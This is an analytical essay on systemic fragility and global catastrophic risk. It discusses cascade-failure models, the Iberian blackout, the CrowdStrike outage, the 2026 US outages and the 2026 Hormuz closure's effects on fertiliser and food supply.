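The evidence from farming for a trade-off between efficiency and resilience is mixed. Over the past six decades, harvests in most breadbaskets have become less vulnerable to pests and poor management while yields have grown, the opposite of what a trade-off would predict for everyday shocks. The trade-off may still hold for rare shocks, since the same farms now need more inputs from outside, but no large modern country has lost most of those inputs at once.

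Abundance seems less important than Manheim's list suggests. Rich countries could already afford to store more grain, fertiliser and transformers than they do, so a lack of resources can't be the main obstacle. The assumption about detection has the best support, from cases such as General Motors' eleven-week search. But companies tend to fix a weakness once it has surprised them, as when Merck planned its second factory. Nobody has measured whether companies remove hidden chokepoints faster than they create new ones.

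A fragile system could fail without bringing down civilisation, so Manheim adds three conditions for a wider collapse:

1. Society depends on complex systems that it cannot replace with simpler ones.
2. Failures are rare enough for technology to become far more complex than people can maintain or replace before one occurs.
3. Failures either set off a chain reaction or come from a single point on which many systems rely.

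Manheim argues that dependence on technology becomes irreversible because firms scrap old equipment and lose old skills when workers retire. Synthetic nitrogen, which helps feed nearly half of humanity, fits his argument over a single growing season but less well over several decades. He illustrates the danger of rare failures with software flaws that persist through many versions. By the time a flaw causes trouble, users may be four or five versions past the last safe one and unable to return to it. He adds that moderate spending on safety can make this worse, because it makes failures less frequent while complexity keeps growing.

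That last argument is plausible but does not always hold. Airliners have become much more complex since the 1970s, and fatal accidents have become much rarer, without a build-up to a larger disaster. Investigators publish the causes of crashes and near misses, and regulators make every airline fix them. Complexity is more dangerous where nobody investigates small failures or has the authority to act on them.

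Manheim says that complete collapse depends on failures becoming more correlated, since several independent disasters are very unlikely to coincide. His examples include Microsoft Windows, which dominates desktop computers, and Spectre, a security flaw that affected processors from competing manufacturers because they all used the same technique to run faster. Buying from two manufacturers therefore gave no protection. Such cases show that one flaw can reach almost everywhere, as several large outages between 2024 and 2026 did on a smaller scale. None of the outages stopped food or electricity worldwide for long, so they are much weaker evidence of how severe a failure could be than of how widely it can spread.

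#### Why too little money goes into resilience

According to Manheim, resilience is a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they have paid for it. A company that goes bankrupt can lose only what it owns, even if its failure costs everyone else far more. Suppose a factory's failure would cost the factory £10 million and its customers £90 million. A backup that lowers the annual chance of failure by 2 percentage points is worth £200,000 a year to the factory but £2 million to society. If the backup costs £500,000 a year, the factory won't buy it.

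Customers could solve this by paying the factory extra for reliability, but only if they know they depend on it. The paint buyers could not have paid Merck for a second plant in 2010 if they had never heard of Onahama. Competition can further weaken the incentive to pay for reliability, because a company loses few customers when a failure hits all its rivals equally. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, a senior AT&T executive pointed out that all the mobile networks in Manhattan had suffered badly.

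The argument shows only that markets left alone will spend too little, not that societies must. Governments pay for many public goods. For example, most members of the International Energy Agency must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. Companies also act when the danger is obvious. In 2008, the head of Ford asked the US Congress to help his competitors, because more than 90 percent of Ford's suppliers also served them and might have gone bankrupt with them.

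#### Ecosystems and computer networks

Manheim contrasts engineered systems with ecosystems, drawing on the ecologist C. S. Holling. Several species in an ecosystem can often do the same job, such as pollinating a plant, and a disease that kills one may leave the others unharmed. This protection arises without design, whereas engineers tend to remove duplication because it costs money. When they do install a backup, it is often a near copy that shares the original's weaknesses. For example, two identical copies of a program will usually fail on the same bad input.

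Ecosystems also collapse, as the cod fishery off Newfoundland did around 1992, so the contrast is one of degree. Markets have some variety too. The coffee brands that replaced Folgers had separate factories in different places, much as several species can fill the same role in an ecosystem. That variety is greatest in finished products and may disappear several steps up the supply chain, where competing brands rely on the same chemical or mine.

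Manheim himself raises the most serious counterexample. Individual computers fail all the time, but computer networks keep working because engineers expect those failures and provide spare machines and alternative routes. He replies that this resilience covers only the faults that designers foresee, and that they cut the number of backups to save money. That explains how even a well-designed network could fail, but the example still weakens any claim that technology becomes fragile by default, because it shows that complexity, efficiency and reliability can grow together when someone has a reason to pay for all three.

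The word "indefinitely" also makes the hypothesis sound better supported than it is. With a constant 0.1 percent chance of collapse each year, the chance of collapse within 5,000 years would be over 99 percent, even if fragility never increased. Manheim's distinctive claim is that fragility keeps rising. His examples make that plausible for some systems but do not establish it for civilisation as a whole.

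### How the structure of society adds to the danger

Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, make a more modest claim. They define global catastrophic risk as the risk of a catastrophic worldwide loss of life and well-being, with the death of a tenth of humanity as a rough guide to scale. Research on the subject has often listed hazards, such as asteroids or pandemics. Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that the damage also depends on three features of society:

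- Vulnerability determines how much harm a given hazard does. A moderate volcanic eruption is worse if important infrastructure stands close to the volcano.
- Amplification is the process by which the harm grows beyond the direct damage. Trade restrictions after a poor harvest, for instance, can push food prices up further.
- Latent risk stays dormant until conditions change. Forgetting how to farm without machinery costs nothing until the machinery stops.

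They think that vulnerability has been growing for three reasons: more connections between countries, greater reliance on advanced technology, and less diversity in crops, companies and institutions. To explain the effect of connections, they borrow an image of 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but if one does fall, it pulls down all the others.

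The image describes a robust yet fragile system well, but it rests on the assumption that the ropes join every ladder equally tightly, and whether the world is like that is the question at issue. Arnscheidt and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the global system differ, and they describe their framework as an incomplete account of causes. They accept that all three trends bring benefits and can protect people against smaller shocks. Because they don't estimate how much the trends have changed the overall risk, their work is more useful for identifying what to measure than for predicting a collapse.

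Artificial intelligence is a recent addition to the technologies that many systems share. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, write that AI is becoming essential to running power grids, transport and communications in the United States. AI in turn depends on data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. A few companies receive most of the investment, and as AI replaces workers, fewer people may be able to step in when it fails. Using several AI providers might not reduce the risk much. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) reports research by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen which found that apparently separate AI systems often share infrastructure, data and patterns of decision-making. For now, many grid operators could probably return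 to the methods they used a few years ago, but that will become harder as experienced staff leave.

### Whether the world is one system

Only about a quarter of food crosses a border, though the share varies widely between countries. Japan, for example, grows only about 38 percent of the calories its people eat. The one-quarter figure counts British bread as domestic food, even though the fertiliser used to grow the wheat depends on imports. It is therefore good evidence that a halt in the grain trade would spare many countries, but it is little guide to the effects of a halt in the trade in inputs.

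International food trade also divides countries into groups. Jehn and colleagues identified these groups with an algorithm that starts with each country in its own group, then moves countries between groups as long as this makes trade within groups denser relative to trade between them. One wheat group consists mainly of Russia, eastern Europe and part of North Africa. A bad Russian harvest would hit that group first, while countries that buy from Australia or Canada would keep their main supplier.

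These wheat groups offer less protection than they appear to. The model cuts a country's exports in proportion to its lost harvest and does not include importers switching to new sellers. In reality, a North African government that lost Russian wheat would bid for Australian wheat and raise the price for Australia's existing customers. Countries in different wheat groups may also buy potash from the same mines.

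Much of Africa is less exposed to a loss of industrial inputs. Farmers south of the Sahara use only about 20 kilograms of fertiliser per hectare, a small fraction of the world average, so they would lose less of their harvest without it. Jehn and colleagues agree that low-input farming would suffer least, but they note that some farmers in every country use industrial inputs, and that the places using the fewest usually have low yields and export little. These places might keep feeding many of their own people but would have little to send elsewhere. African cities that live on imported wheat and rice would still run short of food.

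Buyers can also change suppliers, as Europe did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia's share of the European Union's gas imports fell from about 45 percent in 2021 to 19 percent in 2024. When gas became too expensive, European companies shut much of their ammonia capacity and imported ammonia from countries with cheaper gas. Europe avoided collapse, but part of the shortage moved to Pakistan and Bangladesh, which had long power cuts after European buyers outbid them for shiploads of liquefied gas. Changing suppliers works best for buyers who can pay more, and it can't meet everyone's needs unless some producer has more to sell.

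The hardest test of a country's separateness is whether it could keep farming with its borders closed. Russia comes closest to passing, because it exports wheat, oil, gas and all three main types of fertiliser, although it imports much of its machinery and electronics. The United States has ample food and fuel but imports about 90 percent of its potash (mostly from Canada) and most of its large transformers. China makes most of its ammonia from its own coal but imports most of its soya beans, about 70 percent of its oil and more than half of its potash.

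None of these countries could carry on unchanged in isolation, but each could probably grow enough basic food for several years by eating less meat, rationing fuel and repairing old machines. Smaller countries that import both food and fertiliser have far less room to adjust. An end to trade could therefore be disastrous for much of the world, but it would bring down every industrial society only if something also stopped production inside the largest countries.

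## How a local failure spreads through connected networks

A fault could stop production in several large countries at once only by spreading between them (a cascading failure) or by reaching them all directly (a common-cause failure). Since about 2000, researchers have built simple mathematical models of cascades, which explain how a network can absorb hundreds of small failures and then collapse after one that looks no different.

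### When every part is essential

A system with many essential parts can be unreliable even if no failure spreads. Let Fᵢ be the chance that part i fails in a given year. If the parts fail independently and the system needs all n of them, the chance that the system fails is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − Fₙ)

If a system needs all 100 of its parts to work, and each part independently has a 1 percent chance of failing, the system's chance of failing is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. Manheim uses this formula to show that a system of systems can fail far more often than its average component.

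Independent spare parts greatly reduce the risk of the system stopping. If every part has one, the system stops only when a part and its spare fail in the same year. The chance of that is one in 10,000 for each pair and about 1 percent for the whole system. But if one failure in ten has a cause that also disables the spare, such as a flood in the building that houses both, the system's risk rises to about 10 percent.

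The formula treats a system as either working or not, whereas a farm that loses one input usually just grows less. It also doesn't account for one failure making another more likely.

### Overloaded parts

Failures can spread when the load on a broken part moves to the remaining parts. Suppose ten power lines each carry 100 units and can carry up to 130. If two fail, the other eight carry 125 units each and the supply continues. If three fail, the other seven would have to carry 143 units each, so they fail too. The canals of Angkor probably broke down through a related process, in which some channels filled with silt and the water they could no longer carry eroded others.

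Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, simulated overloads in networks of about 5,000 nodes, which could represent power stations or internet routers. Every node sends one unit of power or data to every other node along the shortest route. A node's load, L, is the number of these routes that pass through it, and its capacity is

C = (1 + α)L

where α is its spare capacity, so a node with an α of 0.2 can carry 20 percent more than its normal load. Motter and Lai removed one node and rerouted the traffic, then removed every node that had become overloaded. They repeated this until no more nodes failed.

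In networks where a few hubs carried much of the traffic, losing a random node seldom did much damage because most nodes carried very little. When nodes had 20 percent spare capacity, losing one of the busiest disabled or cut off more than 3,000 others. Doubling every node's capacity reduced the damage, but the largest connected part of the network still shrank by more than a fifth. Networks in which every node had three links had no cascades, even with only 5 percent spare capacity.

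Motter and Lai also tested a map of the power grid of the western United States. Removing one heavily loaded node cut the largest connected part to less than half its size, even when every node could carry twice its normal load. This result probably overstates the danger to the real grid. Electricity divides among all the available paths according to their electrical properties, rather than taking the shortest route as the model assumes. Operators also try to run a grid so that losing any one large line or generator won't overload the rest.

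*Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) used a version of the same model in which lines fail instead of nodes, and found that the next lines to overload were often far from the first failure. An operator who watches only the area around a fault could therefore miss the next one. *Cascade control and defense in complex networks* found that quickly shutting down nodes that create more traffic than they carry can keep a cascade small. Grid operators do something similar when they cut off some customers to keep the rest supplied.

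### Thresholds

A factory may survive the bankruptcy of one customer but not of five. To represent this, Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, gave every node a threshold, φ. The node fails once at least that fraction of its neighbours has failed. If φ is 0.18, a node with five neighbours fails when one of them does, because one-fifth is more than 0.18, but a node with six neighbours survives the loss of one. Watts called a node vulnerable if a single failed neighbour is enough to make it fail.

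In his model, a small failure can become a global cascade only if vulnerable nodes form a connected cluster that extends through the network. If there are very few links, the network is in fragments and a failure cannot spread far. If there are a great many, almost every node has enough working neighbours to survive the loss of one. Global cascades can happen between these extremes. Once the vulnerable cluster fails, sturdier nodes lose several neighbours at once and usually fail too.

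Networks near the upper end of this range look the safest because they rarely have global cascades, but the cascades they do have are the largest. Watts ran 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 nodes with about six links each, starting each trial with a single failed node. Only one trial produced a global cascade, and it took down essentially the whole network. Nothing about the initial shock would have distinguished that trial beforehand from the 999 in which the failure died out.

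Beyond that range, small shocks no longer cause global cascades, so the model does not support a general rule that more connections bring more danger. The effect of adding a connection depends on its type. A bakery that buys flour from six mills can keep baking if it loses one, and adding more mills makes it safer. But if it loses its electricity, it stops, however many mills it has. Extra suppliers of the same input act like the additional neighbours in Watts's model, while each new essential input adds a term to the failure formula.

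Watts developed the model mainly to explain fads and the spread of new technologies, and he applied it to infrastructure by analogy. He noted that there was too little data on the sizes of real cascades to tell which systems behave this way.

### Two networks that need each other

Power stations rely on communications to control them, and communications equipment runs on electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled such a pair, and a version of their paper appeared in *Nature* in 2010. Every node in network A depends on one node in network B, and vice versa. A node works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the core, the largest connected cluster in its own network. A cascade then runs as follows:

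1. Some nodes in A fail at random, and their partners in B stop working.
2. These losses cut other nodes in A off from the core, so they and their partners stop too.
3. The new losses in B cut off more of B's nodes, whose partners in A then stop.
4. The process continues until every remaining node belongs to the core in both networks.

Let p be the fraction of nodes that survive the initial failure, k the average number of links per node, and S the fraction of all nodes still working at the end. In a large random network, the chance that a node has at least one neighbour in the core is 1 − e^(−kS). For a single network, this gives

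S = p(1 − e^(−kS))

In an interdependent pair, a node must have such a neighbour in both networks, so the chance appears twice:

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

When S is very small, 1 − e^(−kS) is close to kS. The first equation then becomes S ≈ pkS, so the core of a single network can shrink smoothly towards zero as p falls to 1/k. The second becomes S ≈ p(kS)². Squaring a small number makes it much smaller, so a tiny core could not sustain itself, and the core of a pair of networks has a minimum size.

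To find that minimum, write x for kS and rearrange the second equation as pk = x/(1 − e^(−x))². The right-hand side is smallest at x = 1.2564, where it equals 2.4554, so the pair fails when p drops below 2.4554/k. At that point, the fraction of nodes still working falls abruptly from 1.2564/k to zero.

The table gives the solutions of the two equations for networks with an average of four links per node.

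| Nodes removed at the start | Still working in a single network | Still working in an interdependent pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 96% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The single network keeps a core until 75 percent of its nodes are lost, while the pair collapses at about 39 percent. Below 39 percent, the two look fairly similar, so an operator who tested the pair with small failures would see little sign of the threshold.

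Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in a review also called *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, describe simulations close to the threshold in which the core barely shrank for many rounds and then suddenly vanished, so an observer could mistake a collapsing network for a stable one. Interdependence also removes some of the protection that hubs give a single network against random failures, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node fails.

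### How well the models fit real infrastructure

Whether the collapse is sudden depends heavily on how many nodes need a partner in the other network. Many telephone exchanges and data centres have batteries or generators, so they can work without the grid for a while. Havlin and colleagues report simulations of such partly dependent networks, with an average of 2.5 links per node. When 70 percent of the nodes in one network and 60 percent in the other needed a partner, the pair collapsed abruptly once about 25 percent of nodes had failed. When the shares were 20 and 75 percent, the core shrank gradually and lasted until about 40 percent had failed. By Buldyrev and colleagues' formula, a fully dependent pair with the same average number of links would collapse after losing 2 percent. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, lists later work on "reinforced nodes", which can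 keep working after losing contact with the core. A fairly small number of them can prevent a sudden collapse.

Both papers on interdependent networks illustrate the theory with the blackout of 28 September 2003, which cut power to almost all of Italy. Havlin and colleagues include a map of a failure spreading back and forth between power stations and the computers that control them. The map shows the model's results for the Italian networks, with each computer assigned to the nearest power station, rather than what happened that night. European grid operators traced the blackout to a Swiss power line that touched a tree, after which the other lines carrying electricity into Italy overloaded and disconnected. The blackout is therefore better evidence for overload cascades than for a cascade between two networks.

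The models also leave out repair. A failed node never recovers in them, so they can estimate how far a failure spreads but not how long it lasts. For food supplies, duration matters at least as much as extent, because a city can usually manage without electricity for a day but not for a month. *Urban lifeline resilience under compound hazards* (John and Pu, 2026), a review of city infrastructure, treats recovery time as a separate measure of resilience, alongside robustness and redundancy.

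At the global level, the evidence for contagion between different kinds of crisis is thin. In *Failure dynamics of the global risk network*, Szymanski, Lin and colleagues (2013) modelled 50 risks, from water shortages to cyberattacks, using the opinions of more than 1,000 experts on how likely each risk was and which risks influenced one another. They used news reports and other sources to identify which risks were active in each month from 2000 to 2012. A model in which active risks could set off others fitted this record better than one in which every risk arose independently. But risks can also rise together because of something outside the model, and the links came from experts who had already lived through the events. In the better-fitting model, cyberattacks were likely to occur but unlikely to trigger other risks.

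### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33 on 28 April 2025 is one of the best-documented cascades. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary from the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe on the continent's power system in over 20 years. A 49-member expert panel, led by engineers from grid companies unaffected by the blackout, investigated it.

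The cause was excessive voltage, a type of failure that none of the network models includes. Voltage depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. Voltage falls when equipment absorbs reactive power and rises when lightly loaded power lines produce it.

Shortly after noon, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. Spanish and French operators connected extra lines and reduced the flow between their countries. This calmed the swings, but it also left the lines more lightly loaded, and the voltage rose. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) sets out what followed:

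1. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected, which removed 355 megawatts of generation. The plants behind it had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further.
2. At 12:33:16, plants in Badajoz supplying 727 megawatts disconnected. A second later, plants in five provinces supplying another 928 megawatts did the same.
3. At 12:33:19, the Iberian grid fell out of step with the rest of Europe. Automatic systems cut off customers to balance supply and demand.
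4. At 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected, and the Iberian grid collapsed.

By 12:33:18, Spain had lost about 2.5 gigawatts of generation, including small installations, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). This was only about a tenth of the electricity the country was using, and no plant in Portugal had yet disconnected. Cutting off customers usually rescues a grid that is short of generation, but it could not fix excessive voltage, and it removed customers who had been absorbing some of the reactive power.

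The panel found no single root cause. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, leaving little margin before plants disconnected to protect themselves. Portugal's limit was 420. Many wind and solar plants ran in a mode that did not respond to changes in voltage, and some conventional plants did not absorb as much reactive power as the rules required. Spain also had shunt reactors that could have absorbed more reactive power, but operators had to connect them by hand. About 58 percent of that capacity was in use at 12:32, and operators could not connect the rest in the minute that remained.

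The blackout in Portugal and Spain left 60 million people without power, Pacheco (2025) reports in *Obsolete electricity grid triggered blackout in Portugal and Spain, experts reveal*. A small area of south-western France lost power briefly, but the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. Restoring the grid took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication.

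Connections to other countries helped far more with recovery than with prevention. Spain restarted its grid with electricity from France and Morocco, and later with power stations that can start without outside power. Portugal began with two such stations and then drew on Spain. Yet ENTSO-E's chair, Damian Cortinas, said that doubling the connection capacity would neither have prevented the blackout nor sped up the recovery, The Sun reported, citing Reuters. The existing links were evidently enough to restart the grid, and extra ones would not have absorbed the excess voltage in southern Spain in time.

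### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that used its software, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. This was a common-cause failure, in which each machine crashed because it had received the same defective file and none infected another. George Kurtz, the company's chief executive, said that the defect was in "a single content update" and that Mac and Linux computers were unaffected (AllSides, 2024).

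News reports made the failure look contagious. Fortune (2024) described problems that surfaced in Asia and then "rippled across systems in Europe". It also mentioned earlier trouble in the United States with Microsoft's cloud services, which turned out to have a separate cause. The two faults had occurred within hours of each other, and for a while nobody outside the companies could easily tell them apart.

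The update reached organisations with almost nothing else in common. *Global cyber outage disrupts flights and businesses worldwide*, from The Express Tribune, reported that doctors in Britain had lost their booking systems and that banks from Australia to South Africa had warned customers of disruption. Good Morning America (2024) reported that airlines had cancelled at least 2,537 flights. New York's subway could not display arrival times, but the trains kept running.

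CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet downloaded it but did not repair those that had crashed. Technicians had to restart many of these and delete the file by hand. Most airlines recovered within a day or two. Delta took about five days because its crew-scheduling system had fallen behind and could no longer match pilots to planes. The common-cause failure had started a cascade inside Delta that continued after the original fault was fixed.

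### The American outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, systems failed at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency. Gioino (2026), in *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, reports that in one week Americans filed 6.4 million complaints with Downdetector, a website that tracks outages. Microsoft's email and office software failed around the world, and a communications fault at the FAA grounded flights nationwide for hours.

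No evidence has emerged that any of these failures caused another. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the US government said there was "zero" indication that they were linked or the work of criminals. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FAA's fault arose during an upgrade of old equipment. Downdetector's head of research told Gioino that the cluster was "a bit of a coincidence" and that outages were declining over the longer term.

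The outages could still share a background cause. Artificial intelligence has been finding software flaws faster than before, and organisations are rushing to install fixes, which sometimes break the systems they are meant to protect. US officials blamed this rush for the recent outages, according to *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, an ABC News report from 24 November. This is compatible with the government's statement that the outages were unconnected, because haste can make each outage more likely without one causing another.

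Even a moderate increase in each organisation's risk can make clusters much more common. Suppose ten large organisations each have a 2 percent chance of a serious outage in any given week. At least three would fail in the same week about once every 1,200 weeks. If hurried updates raised each organisation's risk to 6 percent, this would happen about once every 53 weeks. A cluster like the one in November is therefore weak evidence of a cascade, but it might indicate that many organisations have become less reliable at the same time.

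### Why these failures were limited

| Event | Trigger | How it spread | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | High voltage in southern Spain | Cascade of disconnecting power plants, in less than 30 seconds | 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain | Lines at the borders disconnected, and operators restarted the grid with outside help |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty software update | Common cause: one file sent to millions of computers | Hours to about five days | The company withdrew the file, and technicians repaired computers |
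| US outages, 2026 | Separate faults, some during updates or upgrades | No known spread between organisations | Hours to about a day for the main services | Each organisation repaired its own systems |

Physical boundaries limit how far a blackout can spread. The lines between Spain and France disconnected automatically, and power plants elsewhere in Europe kept running. A blackout in Europe cannot spread directly to North America because no power line joins the two continents. But a single grid can be enormous. In July 2012, a cascading failure in India cut power to an area that was home to more than 600 million people, though operators restored most of it within about a day.

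Software is not confined to one region, so CrowdStrike's faulty file reached every inhabited continent within minutes. The damage was limited because many computers ran other operating systems or other security products. Microsoft estimated that fewer than 1 percent of Windows computers crashed. A flaw in Windows itself could reach far more machines, although large companies usually release updates in stages so that they can stop if the first computers fail.

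These recoveries were quick mainly because little equipment broke. In Spain, generators disconnected to prevent damage from high voltage. Each disconnection made the cascade worse, but the generators were intact and could restart that afternoon. By contrast, when Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in 2017, some customers waited about 11 months for electricity, even with crews and equipment from the mainland United States. The island's government later put the excess deaths at 2,975. A failure that damaged equipment in many countries at once, as a severe solar storm might, would leave far fewer crews and spare parts to send.

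Recovery also depended on people and services that still worked. Engineers in Spain could call colleagues abroad, technicians could travel to crashed computers, and shops had food on their shelves. This support weakens as an outage continues. Phone masts often have only a few hours of battery power, and hospital generators typically have fuel for a few days. In terms of the interdependent-network models, backup supplies keep the two networks partly independent at first. As they run out, more nodes depend on the grid, so a system that would have declined gradually on the first day might collapse suddenly on the fifth.

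Nobody knows how close real infrastructure is to such a threshold. Skinner describes a 2018 study in which a US government advisory council examined a catastrophic power cut. The council pointed out that a hospital given priority for electricity might still be unable to open if its water supply had failed. It also found that planners did not understand well enough how essential services depend on one another, or how long each could run without power.

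The historical record also doesn't provide a precise estimate of the risk of a global and lasting cascade. If the annual risk were 6 percent, the world would have about a 5 percent chance of going 50 years without one. Fifty years without such a cascade therefore makes an annual risk much above 6 percent unlikely, but it is too short a period to distinguish a risk of 1 percent from one of 0.01 percent. Separate grids and varied software are better reasons to think the risk is low, at least for cascades that begin with a single local fault. They are much less reassuring about a shock that damages many grids directly.

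## The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Recent blackouts and software outages ended too quickly to affect a harvest. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz has lasted for most of 2026, so it is a better test of how closing a chokepoint affects food. The strait lies between Iran and Oman, is 34 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf.

### From February to December

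The United States and Israel began an air war against Iran on 28 February. Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned ships to stay out of the strait and attacked several in the area, and insurers withdrew cover within a week. *The Clock Is Ticking*, by Torero Cullen, chief economist of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), reports that tanker traffic fell by more than 95 percent.

A ceasefire on 8 April did not reopen the strait, and five days later the US Navy began to blockade Iranian ports. On 17 June, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum to end the war and both blockades. Some ships stuck in the Gulf then got out, including several carrying sulphur (Argus Media, *Several sulphur vessels exit Hormuz after peace deal*, 2026). Three of eight stranded Saudi cargoes of phosphate fertiliser also left, with 154,000 tonnes on board (Argus Media, *Saudi DAP cargo transits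 Hormuz*, 2026). The truce broke down on 8 July, and the US blockade resumed the following week.

Since then, oil has moved much more freely than fertiliser. Tan (2026), in *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists*, counted only a dozen commodity vessels visibly crossing on one September weekend. But Gulf producers were still exporting oil on tankers that had switched off the transponders that broadcast their position. The cargo-tracking firm Kpler estimated in *Hormuz reopening no longer hinges on a US-Iran deal* (2026) that crude oil flows were near pre-war levels by 1 October.

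At the start of December, the strait was still dangerous. EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) put visible traffic at about eight ships a day, 6 percent of the pre-war average of 138. It also reported 33 attacks on merchant ships in November and a continuing US blockade. Estimates of oil flow had fallen from about 14 million barrels a day in mid-October to between 10 and 12 million.

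Fertiliser exports never recovered to the same extent. Wongcha-um and Ghoshal (2026, *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis*) reported that shipments from the Gulf were still largely at a standstill in mid-October. Two weeks later, Rahman (2026, *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies*) reported that exports from the Middle East had fallen by 70%.

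Part of the difference is that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can pipe some of their oil to ports outside the strait, and no such pipelines exist for fertiliser. The value of the cargo probably matters too. A large tanker carries about two million barrels, worth $200 million at $100 a barrel. A 50,000-tonne cargo of fertiliser at $700 a tonne is worth $35 million, so its owner can spend much less on insurance and on a crew willing to make the trip.

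### How much of the world's supply used the strait

Published estimates of the strait's pre-war share of trade vary most for urea, the main nitrogen fertiliser. S&P Global put the urea share at 29 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Fertilizer Disruptions Raise 2027 Food Supply Risks* (2026). The research firm CRU, quoted in NTD's *Strait of Hormuz Crisis Disrupts Fertilizer Trade, Sparking Food Price Fears*, said the closure could affect as much as 43 percent. The figures for oil and gas come mainly from IntelliNews' *Gulf war poses major threat to global fertiliser markets and food security*, and the lower figure for sulphur from Processing Magazine's *Fertilizer markets shift from price to supply access after Hormuz disruption*.

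| Product | Share of world trade before the war |
|---|---|
| Sulphur | 44–47% |
| Urea | 29–43% |
| Ammonia | 21–27% |
| Phosphate fertiliser | 23–24% |
| Oil | 25–27% |
| Liquefied natural gas | about 20% |

These shares overstate the threat to the world's supply, because most urea never leaves the country that makes it. *How Fertilizer Policies Could Exacerbate Hormuz Price Shocks* (Arita, Wang and Glauber, 2026) estimates that the closure blocked about 21 million tonnes a year of urea export capacity. Urea is 46 percent nitrogen, so this is almost 10 million tonnes of nitrogen. Farmers worldwide use roughly 110 million tonnes of nitrogen a year. Losing all the Gulf's urea exports for a year would therefore remove about 9 percent of the world's nitrogen fertiliser.

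The loss of food would be smaller still. Synthetic nitrogen feeds about 48 percent of humanity, and each extra kilogram on a field adds less to the harvest than the one before. If every farm cut its use by 9 percent, the world would lose at most 9 percent of that 48 percent, or about 4 percent of its food. The true loss could be higher because this estimate leaves out phosphate, Gulf ammonia and the fertiliser plants elsewhere that ran short of gas. It could also be higher if poor farmers made most of the cuts, because they use so little fertiliser that each kilogram adds more to their harvests.

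### From gas and sulphur to fertiliser

The closure reduced the supply of nitrogen fertiliser in two ways. Gulf factories make ammonia and urea from local gas, and they have to stop when their stores are full and they cannot ship more. Factories in countries such as India and Bangladesh make urea partly from imported liquefied natural gas, so they lost some of their raw material. Attacks also damaged Ras Laffan in Qatar, the world's largest gas liquefaction plant. In its November *Food Outlook*, FAO (2026) expected global nitrogen fertiliser output to fall in 2026.

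Phosphate fertiliser depends on the Gulf less visibly, for sulphur, which factories turn into sulphuric acid to dissolve phosphate rock. Making a tonne of diammonium phosphate (DAP), the most widely traded phosphate fertiliser, takes about 0.4 tonnes of sulphur.

According to the Food Security Portal, the loss of Gulf sulphur disrupted phosphate production as far away as Morocco and China. A buyer who switched from Saudi to Moroccan phosphate still depended on sulphur shipped through the strait, just as carmakers with several paint suppliers had depended on one pigment factory in Japan.

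Sulphur is mostly a by-product, so higher prices do little to increase its supply. Companies won't refine more oil for the sulphur, and when they pump less oil, they recover less sulphur. Qatar's state energy company raised its price from $805 a tonne in June to $890 in July (Argus Media, *QatarEnergy raises July sulphur price*, 2026), even though some ships carrying sulphur had just escaped the Gulf. At $890, the sulphur in a tonne of DAP costs about $360.

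### From fertiliser prices to the farm

Fertilizer prices rose within weeks because traders could see that cargoes would not arrive. By spring, urea was more expensive than at any time since 2022, according to the World Bank's *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies*. Farmers were worse off than in 2022, though, because grain was cheaper. Arab News' *Fertilizer costs to climb 30% as shipping disruptions strain global farming* cites a calculation by Oxford Economics that in April a tonne of grain bought less urea than at any time since records began in 1960. FAO measured fertilizer affordability for maize in Brazil, wheat in the European Union, rice in south-east Asia and soya beans in the United States, and found that it was at its worst for all four between April and June.

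*How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait* (2026), an analysis from the International Food Policy Research Institute, found in September that nitrogen prices were returning to pre-war levels. Phosphate was still scarce and expensive because of the sulphur shortage. In November, Jorge Moreira da Silva, who leads the UN's efforts to get fertiliser through the strait, said that fertiliser prices had risen by 30 percent since the blockades began.

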